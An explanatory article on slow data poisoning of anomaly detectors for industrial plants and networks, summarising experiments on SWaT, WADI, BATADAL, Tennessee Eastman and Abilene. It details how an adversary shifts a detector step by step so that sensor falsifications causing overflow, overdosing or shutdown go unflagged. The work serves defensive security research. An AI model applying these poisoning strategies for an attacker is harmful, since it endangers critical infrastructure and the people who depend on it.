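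A detector that follows twenty signals learns from sets of twenty numbers. If one sensor's readings are always false, every set contains a false number, so the false share is 100% of the sets rather than 5%.

Extra sensors don't automatically restore the limit. Suppose the tank has a second, untampered level gauge, and the detector keeps a centre for each gauge and accepts a pair of readings if their combined distance from the two centres is at most 20 mm. If the untampered gauge reads 12 mm from its centre, the false reading can be up to 16 mm from its own, because $12^2+16^2=20^2$. A false reading at that distance moves its centre 0.16 mm instead of 0.2 mm. If this were typical, the adversary could still complete the 60 mm shift, but it would take 375 readings instead of 300.

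A fixed relation between the sensors limits how far the centre can move. If the plant rejects any pair of readings that differ by more than 15 mm, and the water is really at 500 mm, the false gauge can't report more than 515 mm and the centre can't pass that level. The controller tightens this limit because it lowers the water when the reported level is too high, which widens the gap between the gauges.

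Comparing the gauges works only if the permitted difference between them stays fixed. If a detector relearns the usual gap from accepted readings, an adversary can shift that gap in the same way. Physical laws provide a check that doesn't need retraining. The volume of water in the tank can rise only by the inflow minus the outflow, so a flow meter that the adversary doesn't control can expose a false rise. A small error in each reading may still pass this check, so the plant would have to compare totals over a long period.

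### From a centre to a neural network

The theorems cover some models with more complicated boundaries. The centroid detector can use a kernel, a function that lets it measure distances as if it had first mapped the data into another space. A sphere in that space may correspond to an irregular region of the original data. Kloft and Laskov's algebra gives the same formulas there.

However, the adversary has to send real data, and the ideal point in the mapped space may not correspond to any possible reading. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* calls this a strong disadvantage for the attacker and offers a method that searches directly among possible inputs. Kloft and Laskov accept that their analysis overestimates the adversary here, which is safer than underestimating it. Their attack experiments used a linear kernel because the best non-linear one improved detection only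 from 0.987 to 0.989, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their work therefore provides mathematical support for the extension to non-linear boundaries, but little experimental support.

An autoencoder or a forecasting network has no single centre. Training adjusts many parameters at once, and the effect of one false reading depends on the rest of the data and on how the engineers train the network. The false reading may change how the network responds to quite different readings, or it may hardly change anything. Neither $i/n$ nor $v/(1-v)$ applies, so the tank's 300 readings and the 5.5% to 15.2% of web traffic are no basis for judging how safe a neural detector is.

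The feedback behind the numbers also applies to any neural detector that filters the training data for its next version and computes residuals only against its latest version. Unpoisoned data will usually counteract the shift, and forgetting will usually weaken that effect, but only experiments can establish by how much.

There is evidence that small changes can add up in another kind of model. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) gradually poisoned a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in computer network traffic and flags whatever doesn't fit them. It missed a growing share of attacks over successive weeks of retraining. Increasing the false traffic quickly had this effect within a few weeks, while slower increases took many weeks but were harder to detect.

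A neural network's flexibility can help the adversary. The tank detector's band moves as a whole, so by the time it accepts 580 mm, it rejects 500 mm, and the resulting false alarms reveal the attack. A neural network may learn to accept an abnormal pattern while still accepting the normal ones, in which case the attack would not cause these false alarms.

A model's flexibility can also hinder the adversary. In the tank example, the adversary can move the false readings straight toward the target. With a network, the adversary may have to search for a sequence of false readings that fit the other signals and that the network will accept at every step.

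A small share of false data does not guarantee safety for other models either. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) describes an adversary who can alter each training example with a fixed probability, and only in ways that leave its label correct, yet can still raise the trained model's error on a chosen test case. The result concerns labelled examples, not unlabelled sensor readings, but it shows that the limit for the centroid does not apply to learning in general.

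### When the plant drifts as well

Kloft and Laskov's theorems for an attacker who controls only part of the training data assume that the honest data never drift, although drift is the reason for giving the detector a finite memory. On a real tank, natural changes and the attacker's changes would both move the detector's centre.

Ordinary readings can erase a small shift. Suppose an adversary moves the centre 8 mm and then loses access to the sensor. The detector still accepts all the ordinary readings, which fall between 490 and 510 mm, and after 100 of them only about 3 mm of the shift remains. A shift of 60 mm doesn't fade, because the detector then accepts only readings between 540 and 580 mm, so it rejects every ordinary reading and learns from none of them. However, the constant alerts would probably lead the engineers to reset the model.

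Natural drift before an attack changes how many edge readings the adversary needs. Reaching 560 mm takes 300 without drift, 225 if sensor wear has already raised the centre to 515 mm, and 375 if wear has lowered it to 485 mm.

Under partial control, the limit moves with the honest average. If honest readings rise by 15 mm and 5% of readings are false, the centre settles about 16 mm above where it began, and nearly all of that movement is natural. An adversary who replaces every reading from a sensor also removes natural drift from that sensor's record. Real changes in the tank then reach the detector only through other instruments, whose readings may conflict with the false ones or, if they move in the same direction, make them more believable.

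The 20 mm limit doesn't apply when an engineer approves a large change by hand, such as the tank's summer rise to 650 mm, so false readings in the approved batch could move the centre a long way at once. If the engineer first checks the batch against an independent gauge and then retrains on that data alone, the update also removes any shift that had built up before.

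## How does slow poisoning differ from one-shot poisoning?

In one-shot poisoning, all the corrupted data enter a single round of training, whether the adversary spent weeks falsifying a sensor or an hour changing an archive. Slow poisoning works through many rounds, so each new model affects what the adversary can do next. The last row of the table below is an inference from how the attacks work, because the experiments described in this section did not examine what investigators could recover.

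| Point of comparison | One-shot poisoning | Slow poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | One | Many |
| Order of the data | Often irrelevant | Decisive, because a late step may fail if it comes early |
| Passing the current detector | Not always necessary; a first training has no earlier detector | Necessary at every step if the plant trains only on unflagged data |
| Feedback between steps | None | Each update changes which data the next one accepts |
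| Adversary's budget | Share of the data changed, or size of the change | The same, plus elapsed time |
| Persistence | Until the corrupted data leave the training set | Small shifts fade under honest data; large ones may shut honest data out |
| Traces | One corrupted batch, perhaps with obvious outliers | Many small deviations that form a trend |

### Order and feedback

Let $D$ be the honest training data and $P$ the corrupted data. One-shot poisoning is a single operation:

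$$M_1 = \text{Train}(D \cup P).$$

In slow poisoning, each update $k$ brings honest data $H_k$ and corrupted data $P_k$, and the plant trains on whatever the current model accepts:

$$M_{k+1} = \text{Update}\big(M_k,\ \{x \in H_k \cup P_k : M_k \text{ accepts } x\}\big).$$

The current model $M_k$ is both the starting point of the update and the filter on the data. Retraining from scratch removes its influence as a starting point but not as a filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) warns that an adversary can use this small influence to amplify a weak attack over many rounds.

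Because of the filter, the order of the poisoned readings affects the expected level that the model learns. Suppose the tank's engineers replace the expected level each week with the average of that week's accepted readings, and an adversary controls the sensor. If the sensor reports 520 mm in the first week, 540 mm in the second and 560 mm in the third, the detector accepts all the readings and the expected level ends at 560 mm. In the reverse order, the detector rejects the readings from the first two weeks and accepts the 520 mm readings in the third, so the expected level ends at 520 mm. If the engineers pooled all three weeks in one unfiltered training set, the average would be 540 mm in either order.

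Order can also matter within a single round if the model learns from stretches of readings. Kravchik and Shabtai note that these detectors usually cut the data into overlapping stretches. The same reading is then an input for some predictions and the target of others, so one false value has more influence.

### Budget and persistence

Huang and colleagues distinguish two models of an adversary's limits. In an insertion model, the adversary can give a few records any value, as a spammer can write any message but send only so many. In an alteration model, the adversary can change every record, but only by a limited amount. A budget of "10%" may therefore mean either that a tenth of the records are false or that every record is a tenth too high.

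Slow poisoning has to be measured by how long the adversary needs access, as well as by the share of data falsified. An adversary who falsifies 5% of the readings every week for a year falsifies the same share of the data as one who falsifies 5% of a single week's training set, but needs access for 52 times as long.

How long poisoning lasts depends more on which data the plant keeps than on the pace of the attack. If engineers retrain from an archive that contains corrupted records, a single intrusion can affect every later model. If they retrain only on the latest week of data, the corrupted records drop out after one round, and their effect lasts only if the poisoned model keeps selecting the wrong data for retraining.

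### The boiling frog

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) gave early results from a project that tested both slow and one-shot poisoning on the same network-traffic detector whose gradual poisoning Nelson describes. The fuller study, ANTIDOTE, followed in 2009 and proposed a sturdier detector of the same name. Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked on that study, summarise the results.

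The data came from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. Each five-minute interval gave one traffic volume for each of 54 links, so a week supplied 2,016 sets of measurements. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It kept four directions as its model of normal traffic, and the residual was the part of a new measurement that those four could not account for.

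A network with two links is enough to show the weakness. Suppose traffic varies independently on the links, with a variance of 100 on the first and 25 on the second, and the detector uses PCA to keep only the direction with the most variance. That direction is the first link, so a surge of 30 units on the second leaves a residual of 30. If an adversary sends irregular extra traffic over the second link until its variance exceeds 100, PCA keeps the second link instead, and the same surge leaves no residual. With many correlated links, the normal directions rotate gradually rather than switching at once.

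The adversary in the study wanted to hide a later denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic along one route through the network, so it first added irregular traffic, called chaff, along that route. It could not exceed a link's capacity, remove other people's traffic or falsify the volume reports. In the usual industrial threat model, by contrast, the adversary falsifies the reports.

In the single-period test, the adversary added chaff throughout one week, the detector trained on that week's traffic, and the flood came afterwards. Huang and colleagues describe three levels of adversary knowledge: nothing about current traffic, the traffic at the adversary's own entry point, and the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The third is impossible in practice and serves as an upper limit. When the adversary knew only the traffic at its entry point, chaff that raised average traffic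 on the affected links by 10% increased the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28%. In the 2008 results, the same amount of chaff raised the share from 4% to 24%, and 4% extra traffic was enough to double the original rate.

The gradual test assumed that the detector was retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, minus everything it had flagged. The adversary started with a little chaff and multiplied the amount each week by 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15. The adversary aimed to stay close to the previous week's traffic, so that the detector would reject little and most of the poisoned traffic would enter training. Nelson found that the faster increases, 1.05 and 1.15, took effect within a few weeks but were easier to notice. Rubinstein and colleagues report a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks in which volume grew by 5% a week.

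The researchers named this "boiling frog" poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water heated slowly to boiling. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), written for a 2009 conference, used nearly the same phrase for attacks on network coordinate systems, which estimate delays between computers by giving each one a position.

The 50% and 28% figures come from tests with different conditions, so they don't show that slow poisoning is almost twice as effective. Three successive rises of 5% compound to nearly 16%, well above the 10% in the single-week test. Huang and colleagues also mention the removal of flagged traffic only for the gradual attack. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper from the same project, reports that gradual poisoning needs significantly less chaff and takes only moderately longer.

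### Corrupting water-treatment data once

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader one-shot test in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. They corrupted supposedly normal training data in three ways, trained eleven detectors on it, and measured how well each detector found attacks in uncorrupted test data.

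Random injection added randomly chosen attack records and presented them as normal. Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record. The third method added a little random noise to some normal records. The affected records equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set, and every combination was repeated with three random seeds.

Like Zizzo and colleagues, they relied mainly on the F1 score, calculated from precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attack data caught):

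$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A detector's F1 score is high only when it catches most of the attack data and most of its alarms are correct. A twelfth detector, which Ozbek and colleagues excluded, caught 92% of the attack data, but only 11% of its alarms were correct, so its F1 was 0.20.

| Detector | What it uses to judge new data | F1 after clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
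|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 successive records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
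| PCA | Error after keeping the main directions | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | Rarity of each value on its own | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to clusters of training data | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a point by random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random injection at 1% reduced the recurrent autoencoder's F1 from 0.881 to about 0.440. This was almost as large as its biggest drop under any condition, so further contamination did little more harm. The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually, to about 0.566 at 10%. Noise had little effect on any detector, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each variable's own.

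The three detectors that rely on nearby points did worst. Their scores fell to 0.305–0.398 at 1% random injection and to 0.20–0.22 in their worst conditions. Since about 12% of the test records came from attacks, a detector that flagged every record would also score 0.22.

For example, suppose the tank detector accepts a reading if the fifth-nearest reading in its training set is within 20 mm. Five false readings of 580 mm in that set are enough to make it accept 580 mm, no matter how many genuine readings the set also contains.

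The experiment may exaggerate this effect. For every detector except the recurrent autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so neighbouring moments of the same attack could end up in both the training and test sets. An injected record might then closely resemble a test record from a moment later. They acknowledge this problem, and testing on entirely new attacks would avoid it.

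The recurrent autoencoder's result is complicated for a different reason. Its corrupted training data came from adding individually drawn attack records to the end of a continuous normal recording, then cutting the whole into stretches of 30. Many of the corrupted stretches therefore probably joined records that were never consecutive in the plant. The result shows that the detector is sensitive to bad training data, but an adversary who falsifies a live sensor could not easily produce such stretches.

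### Why PCA looks fragile in one study and stable in the other

The two adversaries used their budgets very differently. On the Abilene network, the adversary shaped the chaff to add variance along the one route the later flood would take. Ozbek and colleagues selected attack records without considering how PCA works, and they stress that their attacks are not worst-case.

In the two-link network, displacing a share $p$ of the records by $d$ units on the second link raises that link's variance by $p(1-p)d^2$. Raising the variance from 25 to 100 with 1% of the records takes a displacement of about 87 units, more than 17 times the link's usual standard deviation. Water-treatment records have physical limits, and the researchers scaled each variable to run from 0 to 1, so a small number of attack records probably couldn't rotate the main directions very far.

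The studies also set their thresholds differently. The Abilene detector compared its residuals with a statistical limit that depends on the variation left over in the training traffic, so chaff could affect the limit as well as the directions. Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold for every corrupted model, using clean, correctly labelled data. This isolates the damage to the model, as they intended, but it also removes any damage that a better threshold can fix. A plant that retrains on unlabelled data cannot choose its threshold this way.

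Different settings may explain some of the contrast. The Abilene detector kept four directions, while the water-treatment version kept enough to cover 90% of the variance. Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more directions did not protect against their attack, so the number of directions alone does not explain the contrast. But in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues show that PCA is difficult to tune for traffic, using data from Abilene and a second backbone network. That difficulty is a reason not to generalise from any one configuration.

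Papers therefore disagree about how sensitive PCA is. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, which compares a deep autoencoder with a PCA-based classifier, calls PCA "extremely sensitive". Ozbek and colleagues found both of their autoencoders much more sensitive than PCA. Both findings may well be right for the data and attacks each paper used.

### From one round to many

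Neither study ranks detectors under slow poisoning. The Abilene experiments included gradual attacks, but they tested PCA and a more robust variant of it on network traffic. The water-treatment benchmark covered eleven detectors but trained each corrupted model only once, with no acceptance rule.

An acceptance rule would have changed the benchmark considerably. After clean training, the recurrent autoencoder missed about 20% of the attack data. If it had screened the injected records and missed a similar share, 1% contamination would have fallen to about 0.2%, all of it attack data that the detector already failed to recognise. A slow adversary would start with readings that the detector accepts instead of injecting attack data immediately.

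A detector can also withstand a one-shot attack but fail against a slow one. Suppose an attacker adds false readings of 580 mm to the training set of the tank detector that averages its readings. If they number 1% of the honest readings, the average rises by less than 1 mm. At 10%, it rises by about 7 mm, and the detector still rejects 580 mm. It would count as robust on a benchmark like that of Ozbek and colleagues. But if the same detector has a fixed memory of 100 points, 300 readings at the edge of the accepted band move its average by 60 mm, and it then accepts 580 mm.

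The benchmark is still useful for a plant that builds its detector once from an archive, or that merges old recordings without careful checks. In those cases PCA's small loss is an advantage, but the plant would have to weigh it against PCA's lower F1 on clean data.

### Is slow poisoning always stealthier?

Small poisoning steps are usually harder to notice individually. Huang and colleagues' results support this for gradual attacks of different speeds, against a detector that compares each week only with a model of the previous week. However, an attack made of small steps is not necessarily less likely to be discovered over its whole course.

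Suppose a one-shot attack has a 10% chance of discovery, while a slow attack has only a 2% chance each week, perhaps because a technician might recalibrate the sensor or compare it with another gauge. After 26 weeks, the chance that someone has found the slow attack is

$$1 - 0.98^{26} \approx 41\%.$$

The slow attack's weekly risk of discovery would have to be about 0.4% for it to be as safe as the one-shot attack. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the chance of discovery each week is independent. If the plant repeats one check that can't detect the falsification, a longer attack adds no risk from that check. Varied checks are much more dangerous for an adversary who needs months.

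How an attacker reaches the training data may matter more than how fast they poison it. Ozbek and colleagues point out that mislabelled or altered records in an archive need not affect the running process. Corrupting an archive once therefore leaves operators nothing to notice in the plant. But slowly falsifying a live sensor also misleads the controller, and may disturb the water level for as long as the attack lasts. An attacker could avoid this side effect by slowly poisoning the archive instead, but would have to return for each update or stay inside the network.

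A slow attack also spreads the evidence over more time. Each week may look normal on its own, but if the plant has kept its records, an investigator can see the full shift by comparing the first week with the last. The investigator must then decide whether wear or a change in operation could explain it. The evidence of a one-shot attack covers a shorter period, and a comparison with a clean backup could expose the attack immediately.

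The slow adversary also risks losing access. If a technician replaces the sensor halfway through, genuine readings start to reverse a small shift, and the adversary may have to begin again. Success can also be temporary. The Abilene detector trained only on the previous week's traffic, so an adversary who stopped adding chaff had about a week to launch the flood before the detector was retrained on traffic without chaff.

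## What have experiments on industrial processes shown?

Most of the published experiments on slowly poisoning industrial attack detectors come from one group around Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In February 2020, they concluded that their detector resisted poisoning. That December, they reported that most poisoning attempts succeeded against a very similar detector, using data from the same plant. Their third paper, in 2022, extended the work to a simulated chemical plant whose controllers react to false readings.

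### The problem the attacker has to solve

Let $D$ be the honest training data, $P$ the false data that the attacker adds, $A$ the target attack and $V$ a set of normal readings kept for testing. Kravchik and colleagues describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{P}\ L\big(A,\,w^*\big), \qquad \text{where } w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\,w),$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad g(P,\,w^*)\le\tau \quad\text{and}\quad g(V,\,w^*)\le\tau.$$

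The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the plant fits the parameters $w^*$ to honest and false data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the false data to minimize the retrained detector's error $L$ in reconstructing the target attack. The two constraints keep the detector's alarm score $g$ at or below the threshold $\tau$ for both the false data and normal readings.

Once poisoned, the one-number tank detector can't avoid false alarms on normal readings, because its band moves as a whole. The group's successful attacks show that a poisoned autoencoder can, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the detector raised no false alarms on normal data.

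The group tried two ways of finding $P$, both of which build it one sample at a time and check for alerts along the way. Each sample is a long stretch of readings that covers at least one full cycle of the signal, so the sample counts below aren't comparable with the 300 single readings in the tank example.

The interpolation method looks for the largest step towards the target attack that raises no alert. Kloft and Laskov proved that a similar strategy is optimal against a centroid-based detector. The gradient method minimises the retrained detector's error on the target attack. It calculates how a small change in the false data would alter the trained parameters, then adjusts the data in the direction that reduces the error most.

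Neither method always finds a solution when one exists, so a better search might succeed where these fail. A success does prove that an attacker with the same knowledge could poison that detector. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence of vulnerability than of resilience.

### Ten recorded attacks

The February 2020 preprint used a recording from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. The recording covers 51 signals over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. They left out five others because their sensors behaved too differently in the two parts of the recording for the detector to model them well.

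For each attack, the autoencoder took as input two successive readings from the falsified sensor and from one related signal, such as the flow into the same tank. The detection threshold was 0.2, with the training data scaled from 0 to 1.

Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at its recorded size. Most of the attacks involved values far outside the training data. In one, a level sensor reported 1.814, although its highest value in training was 1.

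Kravchik and Shabtai then made the attacks smaller, and four of the ten got past the detector, though one of these needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the threshold of 0.2. Adding two more related signals to the detector stopped three of the four, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped the other.

They concluded that neural detectors of physical processes "cannot easily be manipulated" and suggested two reasons. Physical laws tie the signals closely together, which leaves little room for a false pattern. The network was also small, so changing its parameters enough to accept an attack tended to worsen its results on normal data.

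### Seven rebuilt attacks

For the December 2020 paper, Kravchik and colleagues kept seven of the ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. They applied the same kinds of falsification to stretches of normal data instead of using the attacks as recorded, because the recording contains the false levels but not the true ones. A real attacker would know the true levels, but the group's attempts to estimate them were too imprecise.

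Each attack was tested in 28 configurations, with detectors that examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 successive readings at a time. Interpolation succeeded in 25 configurations and the gradient method in 20.

| Readings examined at a time | Interpolation: attacks hidden | Samples needed | Gradient: attacks hidden | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
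| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

All three interpolation failures involved attack 16, which gradually lowers the reported level of one tank. The gradient method failed in the same three configurations. It also failed at every length on attack 31, an abrupt false low reading in another tank, and on one other attack at the longest length.

Half of the successful interpolation attacks needed five samples or fewer. Across both methods, 12 of the 45 successful attacks needed only one sample. Those 12 are closer to one-shot poisoning that passes the acceptance rule than to slow poisoning, because no later step built on an earlier change. In the other 33, the poisoning accumulated over several rounds of retraining.

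The group also tested poisoning on artificial sine waves, where it often took far more false data, in many cases several times the amount of original training data. Kravchik and colleagues see this as a degree of built-in robustness, since a long attack gives operators more time to notice it and natural drift more time to undo it. That robustness looks less dependable because many of the water-treatment attacks needed only a small number of poisoned samples.

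### Why did the result reverse?

Neither of the later papers cites the preprint or explains the difference, so the explanation has to come from comparing the experiments.

| | February 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Target attacks | Ten, as recorded, then reduced | Seven of the same ten, rebuilt on normal data |
| Signals in the detector | Two, or four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
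| Readings examined at a time | 2 | 2, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Threshold | 0.2, or 0.1 in one follow-up test | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |
| Range of the normal data | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Error at which training stopped | Below 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Attacks hidden | None at recorded size | At least six of seven by interpolation at every length |

The number of signals, the threshold and the length of the stretches can't fully explain the difference. Two attacks on the first tank's level sensor, 33 and 36, appear in both papers with the same four signals, a threshold of 0.2 and stretches of two readings. Neither method could hide them in the February paper, even at reduced size, but both methods hid them with one or two samples in the December paper.

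The rebuilt attacks probably account for part of the change. When researchers staged the original attacks, the plant's controllers reacted to the false level by switching pumps and valves, and the recording includes those reactions. A rebuilt attack apparently changes only the falsified sensor's readings and leaves the other signals as they were in normal operation, which may make it easier for the network to learn. Rebuilding also gave the search a better starting point, because the researchers knew what the unfalsified readings looked like.

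The scale of the data may matter just as much. The final layer of the December detector can only output values between −1 and 1. Normal readings ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so the network could learn to predict values well outside the normal range. In February, normal readings already reached 1. If that detector had the same final layer, no amount of poisoning could have hidden a false reading of 1.814, because the residual would always be at least 0.814, four times the threshold.

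The preprint does not describe its final layer, but both papers base their networks on the same earlier work, and several results fit this explanation. All four attacks that pushed a reading above its normal range failed in February, even at reduced size. The group retested three of them in December, and both methods hid all three at every length. The sine waves show the same pattern. In February they ran from −1 to 1, and when the detector examined short stretches, neither method could hide a significant rise above the peak. In December they ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and the methods hid rises of 0.3 to 0.5.

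The output limit does not explain why two attacks in February that falsified a flow reading downwards also failed at reduced size, since the network could still predict lower values. It also does not explain the result of attack 36, which falsified a level reading downwards.

Kravchik and colleagues mention the output limit as a protection because it stops an attacker from making the detector accept arbitrary values, even with unlimited time. But if a plant permanently raised a tank's level above its old maximum, a detector that couldn't output values above that maximum would keep issuing alerts however often the engineers retrained it.

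Together, the February and December results show that whether poisoning succeeds can depend on details few operators would think of as security decisions, such as how engineers scale the data. The February results don't support a general claim that neural detectors resist poisoning, and the December results don't show that an attacker could have hidden the attacks actually staged at SWaT.

### Two water-distribution networks

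*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeated the SWaT results and added two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water-distribution network with 43 signals and nine controllers. WADI comes from a research testbed, a small physical water-distribution network with 126 signals.

Both attacks in the BATADAL test faked a low tank level to make the tank overflow. The WADI attack falsified a sensor reading to increase chemical dosing. The table gives the number of samples needed for each stretch length.

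| Dataset and method | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, interpolation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| BATADAL, gradient | 1 | 1 | 40 | Failed |
| WADI, interpolation | 1 | 2 | 3 | Failed |
| WADI, gradient | 135 | 37 | 18 | 32 |

Each method failed once, but at least one succeeded in every configuration, so success was not limited to SWaT. The evidence is still narrow because it adds only two manipulations, and the detectors monitored only four of BATADAL's 43 signals and three of WADI's 126.

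On the sine waves, the gradient method usually hid larger attacks with fewer samples, but on the water data it had no overall advantage. The researchers attribute this to its smaller steps, which work well on closely related signals but less well on real sensors that are more loosely related. A defender who tested a detector against only one method could miss a weakness that the other would expose.

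### The effect of the threshold

A lower threshold usually made poisoning harder. Most of the tests used a threshold of 0.2, which is a fifth of a sensor's normal range. For a level sensor that normally reads between 400 and 800 mm, that would be 80 mm, a generous allowance.

At a threshold of 0.2, attack 16 and attack 3, which is also gradual, needed only one or two poisoning samples, regardless of how many readings the detector examined at a time. A slowly changing false level produces a small residual even before poisoning, so little poisoning is needed. Kravchik and colleagues therefore tested both attacks again at 0.1. Attack 3 still succeeded in every configuration but sometimes needed more samples, while attack 16 succeeded only against the detector that examined two readings at a time.

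They also varied the threshold for attack 7, a false high reading in a tank. The number of samples rose as the threshold fell. Below a certain threshold, which depended on the length of the stretches, neither full nor partial success was enough to hide the attack.

On the SWaT data, the researchers could lower the detector's threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Most of the poisoning tests used a threshold four times as high, which gave the attacker more room than necessary. A carefully tuned detector might have resisted many of these attacks.

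However, all the SWaT data in these tests came from a single 11-day period. A threshold that causes no false alarms for 11 days may cause many once the plant has drifted, as it had by the time of the 2019 recording that Zizzo and colleagues used. If the detector is retrained only on readings that raised no alert, a tight threshold also keeps genuine changes in the plant out of the training data, and the detector becomes more out of date.

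### The effect of examining longer stretches

A detector that examines longer stretches compares each reading with more of its neighbours. A false reading also has to look plausible in every overlapping stretch that contains it. On SWaT, longer stretches generally increased the number of samples the attacker needed. Hiding attack 7 by interpolation took one sample when the detector examined two readings at a time and 15 when it examined 30.

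This protection reduced accuracy only slightly. The detector's average F1 score over all the SWaT attacks was 0.846 when it examined single readings, 0.826 for stretches of ten and 0.824 for stretches of 40. An operator would probably accept that loss of about 2.6%. The group also ran a short-stretch and a long-stretch detector side by side. On artificial data, the pair took more poisoning to defeat than either detector alone.

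Longer stretches did not always make poisoning harder, though. On WADI, the gradient method needed 135 samples for stretches of two readings but only 18 for stretches of 20. On recorded signals from the simulated chemical plant, stretches of 12 readings were the easiest to poison. One sample was enough in every test at that length, while stretches of two sometimes needed dozens. Poisoning became clearly harder only at 32 readings and above. An operator would therefore have to test different lengths on the plant's own signals.

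### A simulated plant that reacts

Unlike a recording, a working plant has controllers that react to false readings. Kravchik and colleagues expected this difference to matter a great deal, and tested it on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Malikussaid and Sutiyo also used.

The simulated plant turns four gases into two liquid products. The gases react in one reactor, and a condenser cools the result. Other equipment then separates the liquid products from the remaining gas, which a compressor returns to the reactor. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable quantities. In the version the researchers used, 20 controllers keep the plant stable, and it shuts down if a pressure, temperature or liquid level passes a safety limit.

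The researchers started with recorded signals from the simulation, as they had with the water data. They tested every combination of two types of false reading, six attack sizes and five stretch lengths. Interpolation succeeded in 52 of the 60 combinations and the gradient method in 54.

The researchers then poisoned the running simulation. They designed four target attacks, each of which falsified one sensor's readings to cause a safety shutdown elsewhere in the plant. The detector tracked three or four signals and examined 20 readings at a time. The researchers used only interpolation because the gradient method had become too erratic.

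| Target attack | Poisoning samples | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 349 | 71 at most |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 133 | 0 |

All four attacks forced a shutdown. In attack 2, the remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late for operators to act. The researchers still counted it as a success because they had decided in advance that detection at the very end would not count as a failure.

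These are the most realistic results in the group's work because the poisoned detector had to accept the plant's actual response to the false readings. However, the researchers ran the detector on signals recorded from the simulation, so nobody was watching alerts during the attack. They also report only one outcome for each attack and don't say how many attempts failed.

### Why the reacting plant made poisoning harder

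The attacker controls one sensor, but the detector also monitors signals that depend on how the controllers respond. If the attacker makes the flow out of a vessel look too high, the controller closes a valve, the real flow falls and the liquid in the vessel rises. The other sensors report these changes correctly, so the detector will flag the false reading unless it fits them. At first, the researchers predicted the other signals by simple interpolation, and the detector raised alerts on the false data.

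To solve this, they trained a neural network to predict how the other signals would respond. They trained a second model to predict whether a manipulation would cause a shutdown, and for that model alone they list between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. An attacker could hardly run that many trials on a working plant unnoticed, so in practice the attacker would need an accurate simulation of the plant, which many plants may not have themselves.

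Poisoning also changed the condition of the plant. One set of tests compared the same target attack with and without earlier poisoning. After four rounds of poisoning, shutdowns were more frequent at every attack size and began at smaller sizes. An attacker who wants to stay hidden could therefore shut the plant down by accident while still poisoning the detector.

The attacker needs to know the target attack to calculate the poisoning, but the poisoning changes how the plant will respond to that attack. The researchers got round this circular problem by systematically searching many combinations in the simulator.

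The Tennessee Eastman attacks took fewer samples than many of the tests on recorded data but were harder to prepare. The difficulty may also vary from plant to plant. Kravchik and colleagues note that the Tennessee Eastman controls may be particularly hard to disturb, so a plant with weaker controls might be easier to attack. However, they chose their four target attacks after an extensive search for ones that worked, so the four successes don't show how many other attacks an adversary could hide.

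### Detectors that the attacker does not know

In all these tests, the attacker had an exact copy of the detector. Kravchik and colleagues also used artificial signals to test whether false data calculated for one detector would work on another.

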